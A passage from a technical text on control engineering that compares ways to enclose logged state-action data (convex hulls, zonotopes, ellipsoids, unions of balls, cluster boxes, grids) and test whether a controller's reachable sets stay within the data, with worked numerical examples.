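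They also took random projections or neural-network features of images, kept 10, 20 or 30 coordinates, and counted how many test images fell in the convex hull of the training images. With 10 coordinates, between 81% and 95% did, depending on the dataset and the features. With 20 coordinates, 12% to 52% did, and with 30, 0% to 22%. The training sets had between 50,000 and one million images. A drone with ten state variables and four actions has 14 coordinates, which is between the first two cases, although its log may be distributed quite differently from image features.

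What matters is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, so a curve that bends through all d dimensions is as bad as a solid cloud. The drone's 42-number histories may therefore be less of a problem than their length suggests. If its dynamics were linear and free of noise, the oldest state and the three actions would determine the rest of the history, and the points would lie in a flat subspace of at most 22 dimensions. But a flat hull has no thickness, so a zonotope around J that extends even slightly off the subspace fails the test.

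When a typical new sample falls outside C, the containment test rejects almost any J, even for the controller that produced the log. These rejections are false alarms and indicate little about the model's accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues point out that neural networks predict well on test data outside the training hull and conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that most test samples lie in the training hull within a low-dimensional space underlying the network's last hidden layer. But he too finds that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

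Comparing J and C after projecting them onto a few coordinates is unsafe, because a set can stick out of C in a direction that the projection removes. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every point lay outside the hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional pictures no longer showed this.

The share of samples that are vertices of the convex hull estimates the probability that a new sample will fall outside it, because a sample is a vertex exactly when it lies outside the hull of the others. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) proves that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most (6d + 7)/n for n samples in d dimensions. For 100,000 samples in 14 dimensions, the typical error is therefore at most about three percentage points.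 In the paper's example, 15 of 100 random points in a rectangle of area 8 are vertices, so the estimate is 15%. The hull has area 7.27, so the true probability is about 9%.

The proof requires independent samples, and successive samples in a control log are not independent. If the engineer removes one sample, its neighbours from a few milliseconds earlier and later may keep it inside the hull, in which case the estimate will be too low. The engineer can get a more realistic figure for the old controller, though not for a new one, by holding out entire trajectories and checking how many of their pairs fall in the hull of the rest.

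### Padding the hull

To reduce false alarms, *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* enlarges the hull by a margin ε, citing the findings of Balestriero and colleagues. The enlarged hull contains every point within ε of the original. In vertex form, the engineer only adds a correction of length at most ε to the equation Σλᵢzᵢ = z. In facet form, moving every facet outwards by ε also lets in points near the corners that are more than ε from the original hull. At the sharpest corners of log A's band, which are 45 degrees, the new corner is 2.6ε from the old one.

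In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for padded convex hulls, but they use the hulls to estimate reachable sets. They draw M inputs from a known set, compute the output of a function f for each, and pad the hull of the outputs by ε. They assume that the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. They cover the boundary of the input set with D balls of radius ε/(2L), each of which a random draw hits with probability at least Λ. The probability that M draws miss at least one ball is at most D(1 − Λ)^M. If the draws hit every ball, each boundary input is within ε/L of a sampled input, so its output is within ε of a sampled output.

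In the paper's example with a two-dimensional set of initial states, ε = 0.02 and L = 1, drawing 1,400 samples on the boundary is enough for the padded hull to contain the reachable set with probability at least 0.9999. Sampling only the boundary does not work for every function. For example, 1 − x² on the interval from −1 to 1 is largest in the middle. For such functions, the samples must also cover the interior.

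Padding is safe for a reachable set but not for a coverage set. Padding log A's band by 0.1 raises its area from 0.8 to 1.48, and the controller −0.5x then passes up to |x| = 0.68 instead of 0.4. At |x| = 0.68, the unmodelled term (x + u)³ is about 0.04, five times its largest value in the log. Padding also adds proportionally more volume in higher dimensions. Extending a cube by 5% of its width on every side multiplies its volume by 3.8 in 14 dimensions and by 55 in 42.

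An engineer can justify padding if they have a bound on how fast the model's error grows with distance from the data. Even then, ε measures only the distance from the hull, not from the data. The unpadded hull of the pooled logs contains the pair (0, 1.2), which is 0.71 from the nearest recorded pair. Lew and colleagues say the hull has an advantage over a union of balls because it needs samples only near the boundary. This is a weakness for a coverage set, since a log with samples only around the edge of a region produces the same hull as one that fills the region.

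### Including the predicted next state

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* shrinks the set of accepted inputs by building the convex hull over inputs and outputs together. For learned dynamics, each sample would become a triple (x, u, x⁺) of state, action and observed next state. A pair (x, u) would pass only if (x, u, g(x, u)), where g is the learned model, lies in the hull of the recorded triples. Every pair that passes is also in the ordinary hull of the recorded pairs, because the weights that express its triple as a convex combination of recorded triples do the same for the pair.

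The paper illustrates this by fitting a straight line to four points on the curve (x − 1.75)², at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The ordinary hull allows every x from 1 to 3. The line is lowest at x = 1, with an error of 0.47. The extended hull excludes that point because the prediction there is too low to be an average of recorded values. The lowest point on the line that it allows is at x = 1.375, where the error is 0.14.

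In the main experiments, the authors fitted models to seven test functions with between 2 and 10 inputs and minimised each model's prediction within several domains. They then compared the predicted and true values at the chosen point. Over 37,800 experiments, the extended hull gave a smaller error than the ordinary hull in more than 60% of cases. In some it was a thousand times smaller, but in others it was up to about a hundred times larger. Four further test problems show the median error relative to the bounding box:

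| Test problem | Inputs | Box | Hull | Extended hull | Extended hull, 5% padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing two products | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Learned norm constraint | 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Learned norm constraint | 10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Rotated hyper-ellipsoid | 20 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The padding, which is 5% of the search region's diameter, cancelled the entire benefit in the pricing problem. On the seven test functions, padding raised the error in most cases, although a small amount lowered it in a few. The ordinary hull improved on the box much more with 10 and 20 inputs than with 2 and 5. These errors come from points an optimiser selected, so they don't show how much the extended hull would reduce the error across a whole reachable set.

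The extended hull can reject a prediction that no average of the recorded outcomes could produce, but it can't detect a wrong prediction that falls within their range. A model can therefore be wrong in the gaps between the arms of the pooled logs and still pass. The test also needs a set that encloses each state and action together with its predicted next state. If the tool bounds the next states separately, it loses their connection to the states and actions and raises false alarms. For the drone, the joint space would grow from 14 to 24 dimensions, where a new sample is even less likely to fall in the hull.

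## Fitting a zonotope or an ellipsoid

A convex hull is hard to use in high dimensions because its list of vertices or facets gets too long. Zonotopes and ellipsoids avoid this by fixing the type of shape in advance. For the drone with ten state variables and four actions, a zonotope with 14 generators takes 210 numbers and an ellipsoid takes 119, however long the log is. A zonotope or ellipsoid fitted around all the samples is usually larger than their hull and never smaller, because any convex set that contains the samples also contains their hull.

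### Zonotopes and constrained zonotopes

In symbols, a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is the set

Z = {c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for every i}.

If the generators are the columns of a matrix G, the points of the zonotope are c + Gα. The band of log A is a zonotope centred at the origin with generators (1, −1) and (0, 0.2). The first coefficient moves the pair along the feedback law u = −x, and the second adds the disturbance. The zonotope's area is 4|det G| = 0.8. A zonotope like this one, with d linearly independent generators in d dimensions, is a parallelotope, the d-dimensional version of a parallelogram.

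Reachability tools tend to use zonotopes because linear maps and Minkowski sums, the two operations repeated at every step, take little computation. To apply a linear map, the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, the tool computes it by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. Enlarging a predicted set by a model-error bound ε is a Minkowski sum. In the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, the computation needed for a Minkowski sum in n dimensions grows like n for zonotopes and like 2ⁿ for polytopes in facet form.

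The intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. Constrained zonotopes remove this limitation by adding linear equations Aα = b that the coefficients must satisfy. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* that this form can represent any convex polytope. For example, to exclude actions above 1 from log A's band, where u = −α₁ + 0.2α₂, an engineer can add a third coefficient with a zero generator and the equation −α₁ + 0.2α₂ + 1.1α₃ = −0.1. Since α₃ can't go below −1, u can't exceed 1. The new set has five corners, so it isn't an ordinary zonotope. The convex hull of N samples is also a constrained zonotope, but it needs one coefficient per sample, so this form is no shorter than the vertex form.

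Efficient propagation matters only for J, which changes at every step. C stays fixed, so we can choose its shape based on how closely it fits the data and how easily a tool can test whether J is inside it.

### Fitting a zonotope to the samples

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*, give a short procedure for enclosing a list of points. They use it to build starting sets for predicting a system's outputs, but it works equally well for state-action pairs. It first computes the mean c̄ of the samples and their principal directions v₁, …, v_d, which are perpendicular unit vectors ordered by how much the samples vary along them. For each direction, it finds the largest distance from the mean,

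ρᵢ = max |vᵢ·(z − c̄)| over all samples z,

and returns the zonotope with centre c̄ and generators ρ₁v₁, …, ρ_dv_d. The paper's containment lemma states that every sample lies in this zonotope. Because the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, z − c̄ is the sum of its components vᵢ·(z − c̄) along them. Dividing each component by ρᵢ gives a coefficient between −1 and 1, as the definition of a zonotope requires.

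The result is always a rotated box. On log A, a box turned by exactly 45 degrees has area 0.88. The principal directions are about half a degree away from 45 degrees because the actions vary slightly more than the states, and the fitted box has area 0.96.

The principal directions become arbitrary if the samples vary equally in several directions. For samples spread evenly over a square, the directions depend on sampling noise, and the fitted box can have up to twice the square's area. The mean can also be a poor centre. Using the midpoint between the smallest and largest component in each direction instead keeps every sample in the box and never makes the box larger.

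Generators don't have to be perpendicular, so (1, −1) and (0, 0.2) can reproduce log A's band exactly. For data recorded under feedback, an engineer can find such generators by fitting a linear rule u ≈ Kx + k to the log. Each state variable gets a generator that spans its range and changes the action according to K. Each action variable gets a generator that covers its largest deviation from the rule. For the machine with seven independent pairs like those in log A, these generators match the data region, while a principal-direction fit has at least 1.2⁷ (about 3.6) times the region's volume and the bounding box has about 280,000 times.

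An engineer can also list more candidate directions than there are dimensions and use an optimiser to set the length of each generator. Lützow and Althoff (2025) do this in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* to find uncertainty sets for which a model's reachable sets contain all the measurements. They scale the generators with a linear programme and measure size by the interval norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all generator entries. This norm depends only on a zonotope's bounding box, so it is a poor measure of a coverage set's size. On log A, the exact band and the bounding box both have an interval norm of 2.2, although the box has six times the area. The sum of the generators' Euclidean lengths is 1.61 for the band and 2.2 for the box, and using it instead still gives a linear programme.

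All these fits enclose the samples, so they can extend beyond the hull. In low dimensions, where the hull's facets are available, the engineer can instead look for the largest zonotope that passes the facet-form test. Once the directions are fixed, that test is linear in the centre and the generator lengths. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) address a similar problem in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, where they look for large safe sets for a controller. They maximise the geometric mean of the scaling factors as a proxy for volume, which keeps the problem convex.

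### Testing whether one zonotope contains another

Suppose J has centre c and generator matrix G, and C has centre c′ and generator matrix H. Checking every corner of J is again impractical when J has many generators. Kulmburg and colleagues prove that the containment problem is co-NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem stays hard if the two sets share a centre or if C has at most twice as many generators as dimensions.

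The usual test comes from Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. For zonotopes, it looks for a matrix X and a vector β with

HX = G, Hβ = c − c′ and |βᵢ| + Σⱼ|Xᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every row i.

If such X and β exist, every point c + Gα of J equals c′ + H(β + Xα), and every entry of β + Xα is between −1 and 1, so the point is in C. Finding X and β takes a single linear programme. The test is sufficient but not necessary. J can lie in C and still fail the test, because the test requires the coefficients in C to depend on α through one linear rule, which may not exist.

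Both papers show that the test is exact when C is a parallelotope, because H then has an inverse and the coefficients are unique. Principal-direction fits and fits based on a feedback rule are parallelotopes. For log A's band and the controller π(x) = −0.5x with x between 0.5 and 1, J has centre (0.75, −0.375) and the single generator (0.25, −0.125). Solving the equations gives β = (0.75, 1.875) and X = (0.25, 0.625), so the row sums are 1 and 2.5. The second exceeds 1, so J fails the test, and C would have to be 2.5 times as large in every direction to contain J.

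For other zonotopes, Kulmburg and colleagues bound the error of the test. Let r be the smallest value the solver can achieve for the largest row sum, and let m be the number of generators of J, counting the offset between the centres as a generator. J is inside C if r is at most 1, and extends outside C if r exceeds √m. With 14 generators and an offset, the test is inconclusive when r is between 1 and about 3.9. The error is usually much smaller than this bound, and Sadraddini and Tedrake found very little conservatism in their zonotope examples.

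*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) improves the guaranteed factor to the order of √(d/log d). Its algorithm draws random points from J, in directions that adapt to the generators, and checks whether each is in C. The paper also proves that no algorithm limited to a polynomial number of these checks can do better. A sampled point outside C proves that C does not contain J. To approve J, however, the engineer has to run the algorithm on a copy of J enlarged by the guaranteed factor, and even then there is a small probability that the approval is wrong.

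Converting C to facet form gives an exact test if the number of facets is manageable. According to Lützow and Althoff, a zonotope with p generators in d dimensions has up to 2·(p choose d − 1) facets. This limit is 1,584 for 12 generators in six dimensions and about 75 million for 28 generators in 14 dimensions.

The linear encoding also helps when C is a convex hull in vertex form. The test then searches for sample weights that depend linearly on α and, for every α, are nonnegative and sum to 1. For a log of 100,000 samples and a J with 42 generators, this takes one linear programme with about 4.3 million unknowns, whereas checking every corner would take trillions of smaller programmes. The test can again reject a J that lies inside C, but it can't accept one that extends outside it.

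### Order reduction enlarges the set

Each Minkowski sum adds generators, so reachability tools occasionally reduce their number. This step is called order reduction because a zonotope's order is its number of generators divided by its dimension. Althoff and colleagues describe it as replacing the set with a simpler one that contains it. Using a containing set is right for R_k and J but wrong for C.

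A common method keeps the most important generators and replaces the rest with a box that contains their contribution. If it replaces both generators of log A's band, the band, which has area 0.8, becomes its bounding box, which has area 4.8, and the controller −0.5x passes at every state. The software gives no warning because the reduction worked as intended.

An engineer can simplify C safely by deleting a generator, which fixes its coefficient at zero, or by replacing two generators with their sum, which forces their coefficients to be equal. Both changes give a subset of the original zonotope, and merging two nearly parallel generators removes little of the set. On log A, either change would leave only a line segment. A more careful method uses the encoding of Sadraddini and Tedrake, in which the centre and generators of the inner set appear linearly, so an optimiser can search over them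 for a large zonotope that has fewer generators and provably lies inside the original.

### Fitting an ellipsoid

The minimum-volume enclosing ellipsoid is the smallest ellipsoid that contains every sample. If the ellipsoid is the set of points z with ‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1, where A is positive definite, its volume is proportional to 1/det A. The engineer therefore maximises log det A subject to ‖Azᵢ − b‖ ≤ 1 for every sample zᵢ. This is a convex programme, so a solver can find the global optimum.

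The covariance ellipsoid is cheaper to compute. With the sample mean m and covariance matrix S, it is the set

(z − m)ᵀS⁻¹(z − m) ≤ t,

where t is the largest value of the left-hand side among the samples. On log A, both ellipsoids have area 1.26, about 57% more than the data region. They coincide because the samples fill the band uniformly. Under a controller that pushes the state towards zero, the states may bunch up near zero instead. If their density falls linearly from the middle to the ends, the covariance ellipsoid grows to 1.33, but the minimum-volume ellipsoid stays at 1.26.

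The ellipsoid's excess grows with the dimension. A change of coordinates turns any parallelotope into a cube, and the smallest ball around a cube extends √d times as far from the centre as the cube's faces do. On log A, the ellipse allows |x + u| up to 0.28 instead of 0.2, and the controller −0.5x passes up to |x| = 0.53 instead of 0.4. In 14 dimensions the factor is 3.7, so an unmodelled term that grows with the third power of the deviation can be 52 times as large in the ellipsoid as anywhere in the data. The ellipsoid has about 3,900 times the volume of the parallelotope. If the data fill a ball instead, the smallest parallelotope around them has about 27,000 times the ball's volume.

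Shrinking the minimum-volume ellipsoid towards its centre gives an inner approximation. Fritz John proved in 1948 that dividing the lengths of its axes by d always brings it inside the convex hull, and that dividing by √d is enough if the hull is symmetric about a point. On log A, the shrunken ellipse has area 0.63, or 79% of the band's area. For a parallelotope in 14 dimensions, the shrunken ellipsoid covers only about 1/27,000 of the parallelotope's volume.

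Ellipsoids are also sensitive to outliers. Adding one false reading of u = 5 at x = 0 to 1,000 good samples from log A increases the area of the minimum-volume ellipsoid tenfold, to 12.6. The area of the covariance ellipsoid grows to about 230, because raising t until the ellipsoid reaches the false reading stretches it in every direction. Choosing t to leave out only that sample reduces the area to about 1.45, and recomputing the mean and covariance without the sample returns it to 1.26. Robust methods automate this trimming. For example, the minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and fits the ellipsoid to that subset.

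Unlike a convex hull, an ellipsoid fitted to fewer samples can extend beyond the original ellipsoid in some directions, even if its volume is smaller. Lowering t while keeping m and S fixed always gives a subset of the original ellipsoid.

### Which containment tests are easy

The support function of a set gives, for each direction a, the largest value of a·z over points z in the set. For an ellipsoid with centre c and matrix Q, this value is a·c + √(aᵀQ⁻¹a). An ellipsoid therefore lies in a polytope exactly when this value is at most b for every facet inequality a·z ≤ b.

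To check whether an ellipsoid J lies in another ellipsoid C, the engineer writes them as the sets where the quadratic functions q_J and q_C, respectively, are at most zero. By the S-lemma, a theorem about quadratic inequalities, J lies in C exactly when some number τ ≥ 0 satisfies q_C(z) ≤ τq_J(z) for every z. This is equivalent to a matrix that depends on τ being positive semidefinite, which standard solvers can check. Kulmburg and colleagues use a semidefinite programme of this kind to compute the smallest factor by which C must grow to contain J.

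Checking whether a zonotope J fits inside an ellipsoid C is also hard. Kulmburg and colleagues give a semidefinite test that estimates how much C must be enlarged to contain J. It overestimates this factor by at most √(π/2), about 25%. For a zonotope with eight generators in the plane, the test returned 3.89 when the true factor was 3.67. The engineer can also enclose J in an ellipsoid and use the S-lemma to check whether that ellipsoid fits inside C. This is safe because J must fit inside C if the larger ellipsoid does.

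| Shape of J | C is a polytope with known facets | C is a general zonotope | C is an ellipsoid | C is a hull in vertex form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of corners | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Zonotope | Easy | Hard, with a sufficient linear test | Hard, with a sufficient semidefinite test | Hard, with a sufficient linear test |
| Ellipsoid | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |

A parallelotope belongs in the first column of C shapes because it has only 2d facets and its inverse generator matrix gives them directly. When J is an ellipsoid, the engineer can handle the two hard cases by enclosing J in a zonotope and using the linear test.

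Kulmburg and colleagues also compared the two shapes as safe sets for a platoon of vehicles. With four vehicles (eight state variables), the best zonotope had about 1,000 times the volume of the best ellipsoid. Evaluating the controller took 4.0 milliseconds with the zonotope and 0.5 with the ellipsoid. The difference in volume could be much smaller for coverage sets. The limits on states and actions in this benchmark have flat boundaries, which favours zonotopes, and the method used a stricter condition for ellipsoids than containment requires.

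### Skewed and split data

A zonotope or ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre c, so if it contains c + v, it also contains c − v. Suppose a vehicle's log contains steering commands u between −1 and 1 at standstill (speed x = 0), and this range narrows linearly to zero at top speed (x = 1). The samples fill a triangle of area 1. Any zonotope or ellipsoid that contains this triangle has an area of at least 2.

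The principal-direction fit has area 2.67, more than the bounding box, because the mean speed of 1/3 is not in the middle of the range. It also includes full steering at top speed, where the vehicle might skid. The diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) is a better choice. It has area 2, and the half that the data don't fill covers only negative speeds. Adding the constraint x ≥ 0 turns the diamond into a constrained zonotope that matches the triangle exactly. A standard fitting routine won't find this diamond, so the engineer has to recognise the pattern in the data.

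A single zonotope or ellipsoid fitted to separate groups of samples also covers the gap between them. For logs A and B pooled in equal parts, the principal-direction fit is the bounding box, with area 4.8. The smallest ellipse has area 7.54, about five times the 1.52 that the data fill. Fitting each log separately fixes this, as it does for convex hulls.

### Matrix zonotopes describe models

Work on data-driven reachability also uses matrix zonotopes, which are easy to confuse with coverage sets. A matrix zonotope consists of a centre matrix plus any combination of generator matrices with coefficients between −1 and 1. In Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, each element is a matrix [A B] that defines a possible model x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where w is bounded noise. The method collects the recorded states, actions and next states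 in matrices X₋, U₋ and X₊. If D is a matrix that satisfies

[X₋; U₋]D = I

and M_w contains every possible noise sequence, the set (X₊ − M_w)D contains every model consistent with the data.

With one state and one action, both kinds of set are two-dimensional, so they are especially easy to mix up. Suppose the true rule is x⁺ = x + 0.5u with noise of at most 0.01. An engineer uses two transitions from log A, recorded at (1, −0.8) and (1, −1.2), where the noise happened to be zero. The consistent models form a zonotope with centre (1, 0.5) and generators (0.03, 0.025) and (0.02, 0.025). The centre gives the coefficients of the state and the action, 1 and 0.5, so comparing J with this set would be meaningless. Read as a state-action pair, (1, 0.5) would be far outside log A's band.

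The set of models does show how uncertain a prediction is. At the pair (1, −1), in the middle of the data, the models in this example differ from the true rule by at most 0.01, but at (10, 10) they differ by up to 1. If the system is linear, these bounds hold at any distance from the data, so the reachability computation needs no coverage set.

The bounds can be very loose, though. Zhang and colleagues, who fit ordinary zonotopes to recorded outputs, also use a matrix zonotope for a model that takes five steps of history. In one of their tests, the output sets were about 7 times as wide as those computed from the known model at the first predicted step, and 14 times as wide two steps later. Alanwar and colleagues tighten the bounds with constrained matrix zonotopes, which use the noise description more precisely but require more computation.

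For nonlinear systems, the distance to the data matters again. The 2020 method fits a linear model and bounds its error at the samples. It then assumes that the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L and widens each predicted set by Lδ, where δ is a distance within which every reachable state-action pair has a recorded neighbour. Alanwar and colleagues need δ to hold over the reachable sets that the method is computing, so an engineer who picks δ in advance must check afterwards that the union of balls of radius δ around the samples contains these sets.

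## Unions of balls and boxes around the samples

A union of many small shapes can leave out the gaps and notches in the data that a single convex shape fills in. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed a simple version, the union of balls of equal radius r around all the samples. For the pooled logs A and B, balls with a radius of up to 0.2 exclude the pair (1, −0.5), which the bounding box and the convex hull both include. Outliers also enlarge the set less. With r = 0.1, a false reading of u = 5 adds one ball of area 0.03 to the union, whereas it adds 4.8 to the area of log A's hull.

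### Choosing the radius from the sampling density

Devroye and Wise wanted to estimate the region from which the samples come. If r is too small, the union breaks up into islands, and if r is too large, it spills over the region's edge. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2025), in *On standardness*, give a minimum radius for n independent samples in d dimensions,

r > (2 log n / (nδω_d))^(1/d),

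where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball. The constant δ is a lower limit on the probability that a sample lands in a small ball centred anywhere in the region, divided by the volume of that ball. Sharp corners and sparsely sampled areas make δ small.

For log A, only an eighth of a small disc centred on one of the sharpest corners lies in the band, so δ is about 0.16 if the samples fill the band evenly. The radius must then be at least 0.17 for 1,000 samples and 0.022 for 100,000. Because the balls extend beyond the band, the controller −0.5x can pass up to about |x| = 0.87 with the smaller log and 0.46 with the larger, instead of 0.4.

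In practice δ is unknown. Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to determine whether a positive δ exists, so the engineer has to assume that one does.

Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, credit Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal with the convergence rate. If the region has a smooth boundary and the sampling density does not approach zero near it, the Hausdorff distance between the union and the region shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/d). This distance is the farthest any point of either set lies from the other set. Halving it takes slightly more than 2^d times as many samples, or about four times as many in two dimensions and more than 16,000 times in 14.

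The R-convex hull, which is what remains after removing every open ball of radius R that contains no sample, converges faster. Under similar assumptions, its rate is n^(−2/(d+1)), the same as for the missing volume of an ordinary convex hull. But Vu and colleagues know of no efficient way to test whether a point belongs to it in more than two dimensions.

None of these results take the model's error into account.

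### A radius tied to the model's error

The trusted domain D of Knuth and colleagues is also a union of balls of radius r. Its bound on the model's error uses three numbers:

- L is a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, so the error changes by at most L per unit of distance in the joint space.
- b is the dispersion, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest sample.
- e is the largest error at any training sample in D.

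Take any pair z in D and its nearest sample. The error at the sample is at most e, and moving from the sample to z changes it by at most Lb. The error anywhere in D is therefore at most

ε = Lb + e.

In the paper's one-variable illustration, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, which gives an ε of about 0.19.

Since f is unknown, Knuth and colleagues estimate L from extra samples set aside for this purpose. They draw pairs of samples from D, divide the difference in error by the distance between the samples, and keep the largest slope in each batch of pairs. By a theorem of extreme value theory, the distribution of these largest slopes approaches one of three types as the batches grow. If it approaches the reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, that limit is L. They fit this distribution to the largest slopes, check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and add 1.96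 standard errors to the estimated limit. The result should be at least as large as the true L with probability 0.975.

That probability is exact only for infinitely large batches. Passing the test shows only that the slopes are consistent with the assumed distribution. The method also needs a deterministic system, because with noise, two nearly identical inputs can have clearly different outcomes, which makes the slope between them arbitrarily large.

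The samples must also come from all of D, including the rim that the balls add around the data. For the cart with the saturating motor, the recorded pairs alone give estimates of zero for both L and ε, whatever the radius. But balls of radius 0.1 extend to commands of 1.1, where the true error is 0.05. Including transitions from the rim could give the correct values, L = 0.5 and therefore ε = 0.05.

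### Growing the balls and leaving a margin

Knuth and colleagues choose r iteratively. They start with r equal to the error threshold they use to filter the samples, then build D, estimate L and compute ε. If r is greater than ε, they stop. Otherwise they set r slightly above ε and repeat, because a larger D can have a larger L and a larger dispersion. If L reaches 1, the method reports failure.

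The reason for these conditions is that the dispersion is at most r, so ε is at most Lr + e. This is less than r exactly when L < 1 and

r > e/(1 − L).

If L is 1 or more, enlarging the balls raises the bound on the error at least as fast as the radius.

The planner needs r > ε because the real system can end up as far as ε from the predicted state. To keep the real system in D, the planner accepts a pair only if everything within ε of it is also in D. Proving this could take many overlapping balls, but when r > ε, one ball can be enough. If a pair is within r − ε of a sample, every point within ε of the pair is within r of that sample, by the triangle inequality. For example, with L = 0.2 and e = 0.04, r must exceed 0.05. Choosing r = 0.1 gives an ε of at most 0.06, so any pair within 0.04 of a sample passes. One nearest-neighbour search can check whether a pair is close enough to a sample.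 A next state without an action gets only the provisional check.

This margin can be too small for a feedback controller. Under π(x) = −x, an error of ε in the state also changes the action by ε, so the state-action pair moves by about 1.4ε. In a reachability check, it is simpler to enlarge the predicted states by ε, compute the actions for the enlarged set, and test whether the resulting J lies in D. This test needs no inward margin.

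### How well the bound held

The table shows the main experiments, in which a feedback controller tracked the plans. The baseline planner ignored the trusted domain.

| System | Joint dimension | Training samples | ε | Worst error with the trusted domain | Worst error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system | 4 | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Simulated quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153.26 |
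| Simulated robot arm | 14 | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

The paper gives 0.011 for the quadrotor in its text and 0.008 in its table, both less than a tenth of ε. The bound was much tighter in a further experiment, in which the arm had to avoid a table. The worst error over 20 plans there was 0.107, and ε was 0.111.

Keeping the plan inside the trusted domain D did not help when the two-state system replayed its planned actions without feedback. The largest deviation from the plan averaged 12.84, compared with 10.39 for the baseline. The system drifted to the edge of D, left it and diverged. ε limits only the error of a single step, so errors can build up over many steps.

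In their 2021 planner, Chou and colleagues replace the single ε with a bound that varies from pair to pair. The bound at z is the smallest value of L‖z − zᵢ‖ + eᵢ over all samples zᵢ, where eᵢ is the error at zᵢ. They also drop the earlier requirement of at least as many actions as states, and test the method on systems with up to 22 state variables. To bound the error over a small piece of J, an engineer can pick one nearby sample, multiply L by the distance from it to the piece's farthest corner, and add the sample's error. Where the data are dense and the model fits well, this bound is much smaller than ε.

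### One box per sample or per cluster

Reachability tools handle boxes more easily than balls. A box around each sample is the simplest replacement, but if the error bound uses Euclidean distance, the box has to fit inside the ball, so its half-width is at most r/√d. In 12 dimensions this is 0.29r, and the ball has about 970 times the volume of the box.

Grouping the samples before drawing boxes reduces the number of boxes. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) use k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and draw the smallest box around each cluster. They increase k until adding another cluster barely reduces the spread within clusters. Once the clusters are known, the time to build the boxes grows linearly with the number of samples. They developed the method to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers, where each point is the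 output of a hidden layer, so their results don't show how well it works for dynamics.

If k boxes divide log A's band into equal ranges of x, their total area is 0.8 + 4/k, which is 4.8 for one box, 1.2 for ten and 0.9 for forty. The 4/k term comes from the steps that the boxes form along the band's sloping edges. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which are boxes with extra limits on the sum and difference of every two coordinates. One octagon describes log A's band exactly, because the sloping edges are limits on x + u. But in their image tests, boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar inputs than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false warnings and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

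Tight boxes leave gaps between clusters because each box ends at its cluster's outermost samples. The graph of π(x) = −x runs through the middle of log A's band and crosses each of these gaps, so an exact containment test fails even if the gaps are only 0.001 wide. Enlarging the boxes closes the gaps, but the engineer has to justify the added margin, as with any other padding.

To choose the number of clusters, an engineer can measure how much empty space the boxes remove. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) divide the overall bounding box into equal cells and count those that the cluster boxes touch. In their example with five points in the plane, two cluster boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. An exact count takes a lot of computation in high dimensions because the boxes can overlap, so Wu et al. compute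 upper and lower bounds from the individual boxes and their pairwise intersections.

### Grid cells and isolation forests

A grid can also define the coverage set directly. The engineer divides the joint space into equal cells and keeps every cell that contains a sample. The software stores only these cells, so the list is never longer than the log. To check a pair, it rounds the coordinates and looks up the cell. Neighbouring cells share a face, so there are no gaps between them, but a cell can be empty by chance. With 200 samples spread evenly over log A's band and cells 0.1 wide, about 8% of the cells that lie wholly in the band will be empty. With 1,000 samples, almost certainly none of them will be. Requiring several samples per cell removes isolated false readings but raises the number of samples needed.

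An isolation forest uses boxes of varying sizes. Each tree splits the space at a random value of a random coordinate, then keeps splitting the parts in the same way until the samples are separated. The final parts, called leaves, are boxes. An outlier usually ends up alone after a few splits, so a shallow leaf suggests unusual data. Shi and colleagues accept a point only if it falls in a sufficiently deep leaf in every tree.

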